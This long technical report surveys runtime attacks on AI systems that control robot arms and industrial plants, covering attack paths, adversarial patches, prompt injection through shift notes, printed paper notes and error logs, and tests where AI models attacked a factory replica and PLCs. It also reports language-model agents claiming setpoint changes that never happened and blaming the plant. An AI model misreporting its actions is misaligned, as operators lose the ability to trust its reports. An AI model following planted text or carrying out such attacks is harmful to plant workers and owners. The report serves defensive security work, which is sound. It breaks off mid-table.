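# Runtime compromise of AI systems in robots and industrial plants: detection, containment and security controls

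## AI systems that control machines, and what it means to compromise one

Runtime compromise of an AI system is deliberate interference that changes how the system perceives, decides or acts while it is in service. This report covers systems that control physical equipment, such as neural networks that move robot arms and language models that adjust the settings of heaters, pumps or air handlers. An attacker who alters such a system's inputs or outputs can cause a collision, a spoiled batch or a stopped production line without touching the machine. Defending against this draws on computer security and industrial safety, which developed largely separately, and on newer research into attacks on machine-learning models.

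### The control loop and the place of AI in it

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes automatic control of machines as a loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or heater, makes the correction, and the sensor then measures the result. One loop can supply the setpoint of another, and cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

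In a factory, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives motors, valves and heaters. Operators watch the plant and send commands to its controllers through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. If a process can hurt people, the plant usually adds a safety system with its own sensors, logic and final switch or valve. When a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, the safety system brings the process to a safe state, where it can remain without causing harm.

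AI can enter this arrangement at several points. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *When Alignment Fails* (2025), a study of attacks on such models, gives the basic step as A = M(I, T), where the model M computes an action A from an image I and an instruction T. The action consists of a translation, a rotation and a gripper state. The robot's controller carries out the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the network runs again. The learned rule that chooses each action is called the policy. Because each action changes the next picture, a small error at one step can grow over a long task (Liu, Guo and colleagues, *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, 2026).

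Their survey also describes the longer chain of steps in a robot that plans. The system estimates the state of the world from the user's task, stored context and raw observations, then uses that estimate to form a plan and turns the plan into an executable action. In an end-to-end VLA, the middle steps may exist only as numbers inside the network, in which case an engineer has no written plan to check before the arm moves. A language model that plans tasks does produce readable output. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), a software component monitors raw signals from PLCs and robots and translates them into labelled events, and language-model agents respond with control commands in a fixed format.

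Other systems change only the fast loop's target. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language-model agents change setpoints on a working air-handling plant in Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The plant's PLC kept running the equipment, and every change passed through a single checked write path. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated chemical plant with a similar division of labour. Eight conventional control loops hold the process steady, and a language-model agent above them proposes operator-level actions when something breaks. Eleven safety functions operate independently of both, and the agent has no permission to bypass them.

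A model can also predict process values without controlling the process, for example to warn of a failing pump. In guidance on AI in OT written with seven partner agencies, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, place such predictive models close to the equipment. They place large language models mostly in the business network, working on data that has left the plant, and advise that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The research prototypes have already moved language models closer to the equipment, where their output can change a temperature.

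### Why OT has different priorities

Office security traditionally prioritizes secrecy and accurate records. In OT, according to NIST, safety comes first, followed by integrity and availability, with confidentiality last. A controller that freezes with a tank's heater on may injure someone, while a stranger who learns the tank's temperature gains very little. Confidentiality still matters because network and logic diagrams help intruders target their attacks, and CISA and ASD's ACSC rank these diagrams high among the data to protect.

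These priorities restrict the defender too. An office administrator can reboot a computer that seems compromised, but a plant may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Plant components often stay in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five in ordinary IT, and older controllers may lack the memory for encryption or the ability to log errors. Software updates need testing before installation, and some equipment needs revalidation afterwards. A security product that adds an unpredictable delay to network traffic can disturb a control loop. NIST considers a security measure unacceptable if it impairs safety. It is now revising this advice, and opened the process in January with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

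### An example installation

The worked examples use an invented installation, a packing cell beside a heated tank. A VLA controls a robot arm that lifts bottles from a conveyor into cartons, and it gets its written instruction from the production-order system. A PLC keeps the liquid in the tank at 60 °C. A language-model assistant on a plant server answers operators' questions and is permitted to change only the tank's temperature setpoint. It reads the SCADA records and the shift notes, which operators and outside contractors type as free text.

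A command gateway sits between the AI systems and the equipment. It is ordinary software that checks each command against fixed rules. Two protective devices work without any AI. A safety controller cuts power to the arm when someone breaks a light curtain or presses the stop button, and a thermostat with its own sensor cuts power to the heater at 80 °C.

| Component | Takes in | Sends out | Accounts that can change it |
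|---|---|---|---|
| VLA on the cell computer | Images from two cameras; the written instruction | Arm movements and gripper state, ten times a second | Robot supplier's remote account; update service |
| Language-model assistant | SCADA records, alarms, shift notes, operators' requests | A new temperature setpoint | Plant engineer; update service |
| Prediction model beside SCADA | Heater power, room temperature, past tank temperatures | The tank temperature to expect | Plant engineer |
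| Command gateway | Commands from the VLA and the assistant | Commands that pass its rules | Plant engineer |
| Robot controller and PLC | Commands from the gateway; joint positions; tank temperature | Motor currents; heater power | Plant engineer; robot supplier (robot controller only) |
| Safety controller and thermostat | Light curtain, stop button, separate temperature sensor | A power cut to the arm or the heater | None over the network |

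The operators' account for the SCADA screens lets them change setpoints and acknowledge alarms but not reprogram anything. The assistant uses a separate service account, so the records show whether it or a person changed a setpoint.

### Faults, drift and attacks

A false report or a refused command is weak evidence of an intruder, because a system that nobody has compromised can produce both. If the assistant reports that it has lowered the setpoint to 58 °C and the PLC still shows 60, someone may have tampered with the assistant or its messages, but the mismatch can also occur without an attacker. Joo and Kim ran their agents on the live plant 14 times with no attacker involved, and in at least four runs the agents reported setpoint changes that had never happened. In one of these runs, the agent sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with read-back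 values. When it detected that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed the problem to the plant. The checked write path also refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it, though this figure needs careful interpretation because the agents were given the goal of each run but had to discover the permitted setpoint and its limits from the refusals.

Model drift is slower. A model loses accuracy when its input differs from its training data, and CISA and ASD's ACSC note that changes to the production process can cause this. If the bottler in the example switches to glossy labels, the arm may begin to miss its grip in the afternoon sun. This failure is unintentional, and retraining may fix it.

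An attack during development is deliberate, but it happens before the system enters service. Usually the attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. Liu and colleagues classify an attack by the first boundary the adversary crosses, so a backdoor planted in training data counts as a supply-chain attack even if its trigger is an object in front of the camera. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, part of an online catalogue of AI threats, also separates development-time threats from those in service, but it divides the latter into input threats and conventional runtime threats. Runtime compromise, as defined above, covers both.

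Distinguishing runtime compromise from compromise during development helps with recovery. Reinstalling the approved model file removes changes an intruder made after deployment, but not a backdoor planted during development, because the approved file contains it. The two kinds of compromise can overlap, however, because someone who brings the backdoor's trigger into the packing cell is interfering with a running system. A defender who watches only for altered software will miss this.

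An attack differs from a fault because it is intentional, but measurements don't show intent. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. An attacker's pulse and a chance reflection can cause the same perceptual failure. The immediate response should therefore not wait until someone has established whether the failure was deliberate.

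### Four things an attacker can alter

Liu and colleagues list twelve attack surfaces for AI-driven robots. For securing a plant, four broader categories are easier to work with (inputs, model, surrounding software and commands) because each needs a different kind of check. For example, a tank setpoint of 71 °C that no operator wanted could result from a compromise in any of the four.

The cause may lie in the inputs. For example, a contractor writes in a shift note that the new product needs 71 °C, and the assistant treats this as an instruction. This is prompt injection, text placed in material a language model reads so that the model will follow it. The failure is in the rule about whose words may change a setpoint, since the software is unchanged and the note reached the assistant intact. Liu and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from corruption of the signal itself, as with an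 adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make a vision model err when a camera sees it. Better perception helps against such a patch but would not stop the assistant from following the note.

The attacker may instead have altered the model. OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* describes changing a model's parameters, such as its neural-network weights, in the live system. The assistant then computes the wrong setpoint even from genuine inputs. This attack is harder than typing a note because it needs write access to the server or the update service, but the change can persist through every later shift.

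Surrounding software is everything that supplies the model with data, runs it and connects it to other systems. An intruder might leave the model unchanged and alter the program that fetches its temperature records, so that the model receives yesterday's readings, taken when the tank was cold, and raises the setpoint. According to *Physical AI* (2026), attacks during operation can work through communication, timing, services or model updates without altering the training data. A delayed or replayed sensor stream, whose readings are real but old, may pass as valid if the system lacks trusted timestamps and proof of source.

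The remaining target is the commands on their way to the equipment. If the assistant sends 61 but the PLC receives 71, an inspection of the model, its inputs and its software will find nothing wrong. NIST lists unauthorised changes to commands, and false information that hides such changes from operators, among the incidents an OT system may face. An attacker who does both changes the command to 71 while the SCADA screen still shows operators 61.

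Research has not covered these routes evenly. Of the 58 attack records that Liu and colleagues collected up to August 2026, 29 involve perception and 29 involve the interface where a model's output becomes an executable action, with some counted under both. Only two involve context and memory, the channel through which a shift note reaches the assistant. Liu and colleagues warn that these counts measure research attention, not the likelihood of an attack, so the small number of records on context does not show that shift notes are safe.

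### Measuring a detector

A detector is meant to raise an alarm when something is wrong, but it can miss real problems and raise false alarms. In a made-up example, a team tests a detector on 1,000 runs of the packing task and interferes with 20 of them.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Normal runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The detection rate is the share of attacked runs that raise an alarm, 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal runs that the detector wrongly flags, 49 out of 980, or 5%. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, point to an attack. That share would be far lower in service. If one run in 10,000 is under attack, the same detector produces about 500 false alarms for each attacked run. For this reason, CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, and they warn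 that false alarms distract staff and can cause needless downtime.

A low false-alarm rate per sample can still produce many false alarms a day. For example, a detector that tests the tank once a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal samples will raise about 86 false alarms a day. A detection rate covers only the attacks that were tested, and an adversary can choose a different one.

Detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the alarm, and the delay a plant can tolerate depends on the machine. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 20 centimetres in 0.4 seconds. Temperature changes more slowly. In the test chamber of Joo and Kim, it responded to a new supply-air setpoint with a time constant of about three hours, meaning that it took that long to complete roughly 63% of its change. An alarm that came after ten minutes would be useless for the arm but might be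 acceptable for such a chamber. Slow processes also have a drawback, because the temperature gives little evidence of trouble in those first ten minutes.

### Security and functional safety

Security is resistance to an adversary. Functional safety limits the harm from failures through safety functions, which are protective actions, such as a stop, carried out by equipment built and verified for the purpose. Feng and colleagues argue that the two should merge into a single notion of safety for AI-driven robots, since a deliberate and an accidental failure can end in the same collision. This argument is persuasive for the design of the machine, but the cause matters once the machine has stopped. A worn sensor needs replacing, whereas an intruder who still has a password can repeat the attack as soon as production resumes.

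Functional safety needs security because its calculations assume that failures are independent. If two protective devices each fail once in a thousand demands for unrelated reasons, both fail together about once in a million. An adversary who can reach both over a network may disable them together, and the one-in-a-million figure then no longer applies. Designers once kept safety systems physically separate from the rest of the plant, but NIST observes that some modern ones communicate with the control system. The thermostat in the example has no network connection, which helps with both security and safety.

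Security needs functional safety because some attack will eventually get through. The thermostat cuts the heater at 80 °C whether the cause is a forged command, a backdoor or a stuck relay, without detecting any of them. It protects only against the hazard its designers anticipated, so a tank at 71 °C may ruin the product for days without tripping it.

Stopping a plant also costs money. In the simulations of Vyas and Mercangöz, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop when no agent intervened, at a loss of $399,000 under the benchmark's assumed prices. The scenarios were faults, not attacks, but an adversary who wants only to halt production could try to do so by triggering the protective equipment.

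## Finding the ways in through software, accounts and networks

An intruder who wants to spoil a batch or damage the robot arm must first reach something that can change the tank or the arm. An attack-path map records the routes an intruder could take, so that the plant can close the most dangerous ones first. Few operators seem to have made one. In an industry survey by Takepoint Research for two security vendors, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity, according to *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a release from Nozomi Networks, one of the sponsors.

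The engineer starts by listing every component that can change anything the AI system or the equipment acts on, such as instructions, input data, model files, settings or commands. The engineer then records who can reach each component and links the entries into paths, each leading from a starting point, such as a stolen password, to a physical effect. Finally, the engineer ranks the paths by the access they need and the harm they can cause.

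### Components that can write

The easiest way to find the routes in is to work backwards from the equipment. In the example installation, the PLC receives the assistant's setpoint changes through the command gateway. Operators also change setpoints on their screens, and those changes go from the SCADA server to the PLC, bypassing the gateway. The plant engineer's laptop can replace the PLC's program. The supplier's remote account can also bypass the gateway and reprogram the robot controller directly.

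Working back from the models adds the update service and the production-order system to the list, and leads to the SCADA server again. Anyone who types a shift note also belongs on the list, although that route works by manipulating the model's input. The prediction model sends no commands, but it is included because staff compare the tank's temperature with its prediction. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that operators may also apply their guidance to traditional statistical models and logic-based automation, so even a simple regression formula is not exempt.

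A list of accounts can miss connections that software keeps open. The US consulting firm Booz Allen published an example on 6 October 2026, from tests in which AI models attacked an isolated replica of a factory network in Chantilly, Virginia. The network had hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robot arm. One model discovered that a SCADA gateway, a server linking the supervisory software to the equipment, held logged-in sessions to 14 operational technology (OT) devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). From that server, an intruder could send commands to the controllers and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. The model took over a control-room display but only inferred that it could hide a manipulated process from operators, according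 to Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*.

The SCADA server in the example is in a similar position. An intruder who controlled it could change the setpoint and falsify both the operators' screens and the assistant's records.

### Who can reach each component

The map needs to record network connections as well as accounts, since a software flaw can let an attacker in without a password. In May, Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer of robot arms, disclosed such a flaw in *CVE-2026-8153* (2026). The Dashboard Server, a network service in the company's PolyScope 5 software, passes text to the operating system without properly neutralizing special characters. Anyone who can reach the service's port can therefore run code on the robot without logging in. The flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS 3.1, a common severity scale.

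An attacker can exploit the flaw remotely only if the owner has enabled the Dashboard Server and the attacker can reach its port. Company firewalls usually block direct connections from the internet, but an attacker may be able to reach the port from a compromised computer on the same local network. Version 5.25.1 fixes the flaw. Owners who cannot update immediately can disable the service if their application does not need it, or restrict access to trusted computers.

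If the arm in the packing cell had this flaw and met both conditions, the supplier's password would offer little protection. An intruder's code would run on the robot controller, beyond the command gateway, so the gateway would not check the code's commands.

Sources differ on whether anyone has exploited the flaw. Universal Robots wrote on 11 May that CISA had received no reports of public exploitation. CISA's assessment of 8 May, reproduced in GCVE (2026), lists exploitation as "none" but classes the attack as automatable and its technical impact as total. Positive Technologies' database entry *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026), updated on 31 May, describes exploitation as confirmed. Neither the vendor nor CISA has corroborated that claim, but an owner has little to gain by waiting for corroboration before updating.

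Attackers can connect to some controllers without exploiting a software flaw. Since at least March 2026, a group that CISA and its partners believe to be affiliated with Iran has targeted PLCs in US government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. The intruders install the manufacturer's legitimate configuration software on rented computers and use it to connect to controllers exposed to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*. The FBI found that they had extracted project files and manipulated the data on operators' displays. An AI assistant that took its readings from such a display system could receive the same false values, even if the intruders did not know the assistant existed.

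Exposed controllers also attract automated traffic. Between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data over Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol, sent to 14,426 internet addresses. Attempts to write data came from one machine. A plant should therefore test whether its controllers respond to requests from outside its network, because its network diagram may omit some connections.

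### Ranking the paths

For the packing cell, a workable rule is to sort the paths by physical consequence, then by ease of access where the consequences are similar. Possible injury comes first, followed by damaged equipment or lost product, then a stopped line. A batch may count as lost even if the machinery survives. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical factory where the machines still run but no customer can trust the temperature and inspection records. By that standard, the bottler could lose a batch that had stayed at 60 °C because of false records alone.

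The table applies when the light curtain, stop button and thermostat work. An attack that also disabled the safety controller would have worse consequences. The top row applies to an arm with an unpatched flaw like the one in PolyScope.

| Path, highest priority first | Access needed | Worst likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the robot controller's network service | A connection to the cell network; no password | The arm throws a bottle past the light curtain and injures someone |
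| Robot supplier's remote account | One password, usable from outside the plant | The same |
| Plant engineer's account | One password and a connection inside the plant | The same, or a spoiled batch; the intruder can also rewrite the gateway's rules |
| Assistant's service account | A password stored on the plant server | A wrong tank temperature within the gateway's limits; a lost batch |
| SCADA server | Administrator rights on the server | A wrong temperature behind false screens; several lost batches |
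| Update service | Control of the server that distributes updates | Altered models whose commands must still pass the gateway; broken bottles or a lost batch |

The top two paths have inexpensive remedies. The plant can update the robot or turn off the vulnerable service, and it can enable the supplier's account only during booked maintenance. The engineer's account is harder to secure because it has access to both the AI systems and the gateway meant to limit them. Using separate accounts for the AI systems and the gateway would prevent one stolen password from opening both. Dividing the network into zones would add steps to several paths at once.

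Ratings of access and consequence are judgements, and a ranking may hide a bad guess about either. The engineer should record the reason for each entry and revise the entry when a supplier adds a service or someone gives the assistant a new permission.

### How far process knowledge limits attackers

An intruder who reaches a controller still needs to know which command will cause damage. In the second quarter of 2026, someone broke into the refrigeration system of an Israeli food producer, switched the gas cooler and receiver valves to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. The intruder also locked the operators out by changing the central controller's credentials. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the originals.

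Sending such commands is easy, but an attacker needs to know refrigeration engineering to work out that these valve positions would return liquid to the compressors. Help Net Security draws this conclusion from the quarterly review by Kaspersky's industrial security team. The review covers roughly forty incidents, most of them conventional phishing, backdoors or ransomware. It also includes ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. Its developers finished the part that spreads through USB drives, but the function meant to raise chlorine levels only adds text to a configuration file. A mistake in the malware's target check makes it delete itself before it changes that file.

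Language models could supply some of the missing knowledge. An unidentified intruder who used Claude and GPT-4.1 broke into nine Mexican government entities between December 2025 and February 2026. At the municipal water utility in Monterrey, the intruder was looking for data to steal until Claude identified an industrial gateway as a valuable target. The attack on the gateway failed because the utility had good passwords. Dragos, the industrial security company that examined the intrusion, found no evidence that the intruder had seen anything behind the gateway.

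Planning tests suggest a similar gap between choosing a target and completing an attack. The security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, but the models sometimes omitted essential steps or assumed access they did not have. The top three models fully succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of cases, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*.

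In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could go beyond planning an attack and use network access to a PLC to cause lasting physical harm. They connected four commercial PLCs to simulated processes. Each agent received the controller's address, a description of the process and a harmful objective, but had to work out the protocol and which variables mattered. It had up to 100 actions and one hour, and succeeded if it held the harmful condition for 30 seconds.

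The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 runs, or 31.3%. In 98 runs they never obtained a valid reading from the controller. In another 62 they changed a variable that the process used but could not sustain the objective. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models succeeded in 5 to 15 each. The average is therefore a poor measure of the risk from the most capable model. GPT 5.5 is no longer the strongest model available.

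One of the processes resembles the example tank. The agent had to hold the temperature above 130 °C, while a protective trip forced cooling above 135 °C. In this process and one that combined temperature with liquid level, agents changed a relevant variable in 70 runs and caused a disturbance lasting at least five seconds in 65 of them, but achieved the full objective in only 39. Zhou and colleagues also found that, after a relevant change, the success rate was 44.2% for agents with less information about the process and 64.0% for those with more. Read-only access to SCADA records is therefore worth protecting, even though a list of components that can write would not include it.

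The assistant in the packing cell could spare an intruder much of this work. It already has a working command for changing the tank's setpoint, so whoever controls it need not identify the protocol or search for the right variable. Once the setpoint changes, the PLC will hold the tank at the new temperature. This is an inference, because *PLCBench* did not test an assistant of this kind, but it is still a good reason to rank the assistant's service account higher than its single permission might suggest.

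### The time available to defenders

In one of the Booz Allen tests, a model went from breaching the network perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, according to the Greek outlet Infocom, an agent took minutes to find the robot arm's programming interface, gain administrator rights, map the protection zones and movement limits, and move the arm. The models met all eight of the company's objectives. They started with the subnetwork boundaries and general directions, but no source code or engineering documents.

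People approved every exploit and every action with a physical effect, so these results don't amount to eight autonomous attacks. Booz Allen chose the objectives, built the environment and did not name the two models. Eurasia Review notes that only independent replication could establish how broadly the findings apply. Infocom adds that the consequences in a real plant would depend on its architecture, equipment and mechanical safeguards.

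Even so, organizations may need much longer than 16 minutes to approve a response. Booz Allen's *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* reports 45 minutes from the first alert on a computer to an incident commander's approval. Its automated attacker took over the whole domain, the central system of accounts and permissions, in six minutes. These figures come from research for a product Booz Allen sells, and they may not apply to a plant. If they did, and the alert came at the moment of the perimeter breach, approval would arrive 29 minutes after the model had begun acting in the control zone. For the packing cell, it would be safer to agree in advance which connections staff or software may cut without approval, provided cutting them leaves the equipment in a safe state.

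A well-defended office network can give defenders much more time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with separate account systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated endpoint protection. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the target domain in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a routing mistake gave them a better starting position than intended. No security team was watching the network, so the test does not show whether people would have caught the models in that time. The network contained no industrial equipment, but the results are relevant to plants that attackers enter through the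 business network, where the best chance to intervene may come before an intruder reaches the control zone.

Some steps are still slow or expensive. TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used AI to adapt an exploit from one PLC to another. The work required substantial expert input, and its final stage cost more than $500 in model use. An attempt to extend the exploit then left the PLC unusable. The models in the Booz Allen tests largely avoided this difficulty by using the devices' own protocols and default passwords.

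Simple settings also helped in those tests. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. Firewalls, network separation and endpoint protection slowed or blocked some actions, though the models often found another way. The models also became harder to detect once they used native protocols and connections that the equipment already trusted. Booz Allen therefore recommends monitoring changes to controllers and industrial functions, removing default or reused passwords, and restricting remote access.

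### Incidents aimed at the AI component

None of the real industrial incidents described above is confirmed to have targeted an AI component. In the Monterrey intrusion, the attacker used AI as a tool. Over roughly six months in 2026, other intruders disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a UK gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

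This absence is weak evidence that AI components are safe. Attackers have had easier targets, such as exposed PLCs, and AI systems that can issue commands may still be too rare to attract many of them. The number of plants running such systems is also unknown, so a meaningful attack rate can't be calculated. If 100 plants with equal and independent risks each ran one for a year, a true compromise rate of 3% a year would still produce no confirmed compromises about 5% of the time. If investigators recognized only one compromise in five, a true rate of about 15% would produce no confirmed compromises equally often.

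An AI agent can misreport its actions without an attacker, as Joo and Kim's trials showed, so an investigator who finds a wrong setpoint may blame the model and miss a compromise. In the Takepoint survey, just over a third of respondents had controls to protect AI tools and models against manipulation, adversarial inputs or supply-chain compromise. Only 7.6% were very confident in those controls because they had tested them.

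The sabotage software fast16, whose core components date from 2005, is an older precedent for attacking a calculation instead of a machine. It spread through Windows networks and altered the results of engineering simulations. One of its mechanisms operated only in explosion and compression simulations above a density of 30 g/cm³, which uranium or plutonium reaches when compressed in a nuclear weapon. Engineers received distorted results with no sign of a fault. Fast16 did not target AI, but an intruder who altered the packing cell's prediction model could cause a similar problem, because staff would compare the tank with a false prediction. To investigate, they would need the model file that was running at the time, its inputs and outputs, and an independent record of the tank's temperature.

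## Finding the ways in through the model's inputs and training

An attacker can also influence an AI system without a password or a network connection. A camera photographs whatever someone puts in front of it, and the assistant in the example installation reads whatever a contractor types into the shift notes. The attack-path map therefore needs entries for people who can disturb a sensor, place objects in the robot's view or write text that a model will read, and for anyone who could have tampered with a model before the plant bought it.

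*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), represents a robot's policy as π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l), the probability that the model chooses action a at time t, given its observations o up to that time and a written instruction l. The observations are camera images and, in some models, the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. Adversarial patches and false sensor readings change o. Prompt injection can enter through l or through text visible in an image. A backdoor is part of the policy π itself.

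### Adversarial patches

A VLA's visual encoder turns each image into numbers that the rest of the network uses to choose a movement. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, found by search, that shifts those numbers enough to change the movement. The attack doesn't require altering the robot's software, because the camera captures the pattern along with the rest of the scene.

In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) designed a patch that draws the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and pushes the arm towards a sharply curving path. The arm then has to keep correcting itself and often runs out of time.

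The attacker in this test cannot change the model or command the robot, but needs information from inside the model, such as which parts of the image it attends to. The attacker also needs a recording of the start of a run, including the robot's positions and actions. With the first 30 frames of the recording, the patch made 81.0% of runs fail in LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks. With 10 frames, an average of 58.7% failed.

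The researchers then printed an 18-centimetre square patch and mounted it facing a fixed overhead camera. The arm ran OpenVLA, a freely available VLA, and attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. Success fell from 72% to 12% when the arm had to put a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% when it had to move a toy tiger between bowls. Chance cannot plausibly explain drops this large over that many runs.

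It is less clear how much of the fall the pattern itself caused. The researchers did not report a test with a harmless board of the same size, and an unfamiliar square in the middle of the scene may disturb a VLA whatever is printed on it. Even without a patch, the arm failed 28% and 42% of its runs.

### Why attack rates need baselines

Papers on patches usually report an attack success rate, the share of runs that fail while the patch is present. The rate includes runs that would have failed without the patch. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports enough comparisons to show how much those runs raise the rate.

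The DURA method produces a patch that resembles an ordinary picture instead of coloured noise. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by gradually removing noise, and steers that process towards a picture that makes the robot take an action the attacker has chosen. In the black-box version, the attacker sees only the actions the model returns for each image and instruction.

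The table gives the share of failed runs for OpenVLA in LIBERO. For setting A, Han and colleagues made the patch using a model trained on simulated tasks, and for setting B they used a model trained on recordings of real robots. They call setting B "physical", but both sets of results come from simulation. TMA-NES is an older attack that they adapted for comparison.

| Condition | All tasks | Long tasks only |
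|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| Harmless patch | 39.5% | 67.0% |
| TMA-NES, setting A | 42.3% | 60.0% |
| TMA-NES, setting B | 39.3% | 53.0% |
| DURA, setting A | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| DURA, setting B | 79.3% | 74.0% |

DURA's rate of 86.0% is 46.5 percentage points higher than the rate for a harmless patch. If every run that fails with a harmless patch would also fail with DURA's, the attack ruined about 77% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. The same calculation gives about 66% in setting B. These are still large effects, but on long tasks in setting B the attack's rate was only seven points higher than the harmless patch's. A harmless patch did slightly more damage than TMA-NES, so the 39.3% rate for TMA-NES does not mean that the attack works on two runs in five.

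Baselines can also strengthen a result. DURA's black-box patch made every run fail on a different VLA, π0-FAST, compared with failure rates of 14.5% without a patch and 20.8% with a harmless one.

A "black-box" attack can require more access than the term suggests. By default, DURA makes 204,800 queries for each patch, in 100 rounds of 2,048. The packing cell's VLA chooses ten actions a second, so at that speed the queries would take almost six hours. The attacker must also submit chosen images, which a bystander cannot do. Someone with a copy of the model could develop the patch elsewhere and bring only the finished print to the plant.

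Han and colleagues used the patch to interrupt a real robot arm as it put bread in a basket. The arm stopped when they placed the patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is stronger evidence that the patch caused the stoppages than a single failure would be, but they give no success rate for the real arm.

In the packing cell, a frozen arm stops the line. An arm that moves the wrong way could break bottles, but the patch does not affect the light curtain or the stop button. The patch must also cover enough of the image to work. When the attacker had full access to the model, a DURA patch covering 2% of the image made 77% of runs fail on one group of tasks, and one covering 5% made 99% fail. Patches covering 1% or less had modest effects. Staff inspecting the cell are therefore looking for something visible, though it may resemble a label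 or a poster.

### Text that a model sees or reads

Prompt injection takes less technical skill because the attacker writes ordinary sentences. A language model processes its operator's request together with the other material it is given, and it cannot reliably distinguish the operator's instructions from instructions planted in that material. If the model plans a robot's work from photographs, the attacker can write the instructions on a sheet of paper that appears in them.

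Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a robot's worktable with fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note below the baskets. They gave the photographs to three models that accept images and text, along with a command such as placing a fruit in the blue basket, and asked for a plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the attacker's intended plan in 29.4% of trials, GPT-4o in 27.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B in only 5.0%. A note that wished the reader a nice day produced no such plans, so the attack rates need no baseline correction.

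Those averages combine 20 notes that varied widely in effectiveness. Five notes that resembled general workplace labels never succeeded. Notes that imitated a system, operator or safety message succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. An attacker who had tried a few notes would choose a strong one, so the averages understate the risk from such an attacker.

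More detailed commands did not reliably prevent attacks. Notes that proposed a new sorting rule failed every time when the operator's command named only a destination. When the command stated a sorting rule, these notes succeeded in 20% of trials on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's written reasoning referred to the note, so better image recognition would not have prevented them. Covering all text in the photographs stopped every attack, but a packing robot that has to read bottle labels could not use this defense.

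The experiment's 5,670 trials consist of 567 combinations of model, scene, command and note, each repeated ten times at a setting that makes answers nearly identical, so they provide less independent evidence than 5,670 different combinations would. The experiment also moved no robot and tested models that write plans, whereas the packing cell's VLA produces movements directly. But the VLA takes a written instruction from the production-order system, and anyone who can edit an order can change that instruction without printing a note.

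The assistant is more exposed to text because its task includes reading records. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested a similar arrangement in cloud computing, where language-model agents read error logs and repair the systems that produced them. The attacker needs no special account, because a program that fails on a user's input often copies that input into its log, where an agent may later read it as a repair instruction.

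Shah placed 32 attack texts in realistic logs and similar records, and ran each five times on eight models that were allowed to investigate and fix problems. The main measure was how often a model's first dangerous command copied the attacker's command word for word. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Here are four of the eight models:

| Model | Copied the attacker's command | Any dangerous command, poisoned logs | Any dangerous command, harmless logs |
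|---|---|---|---|
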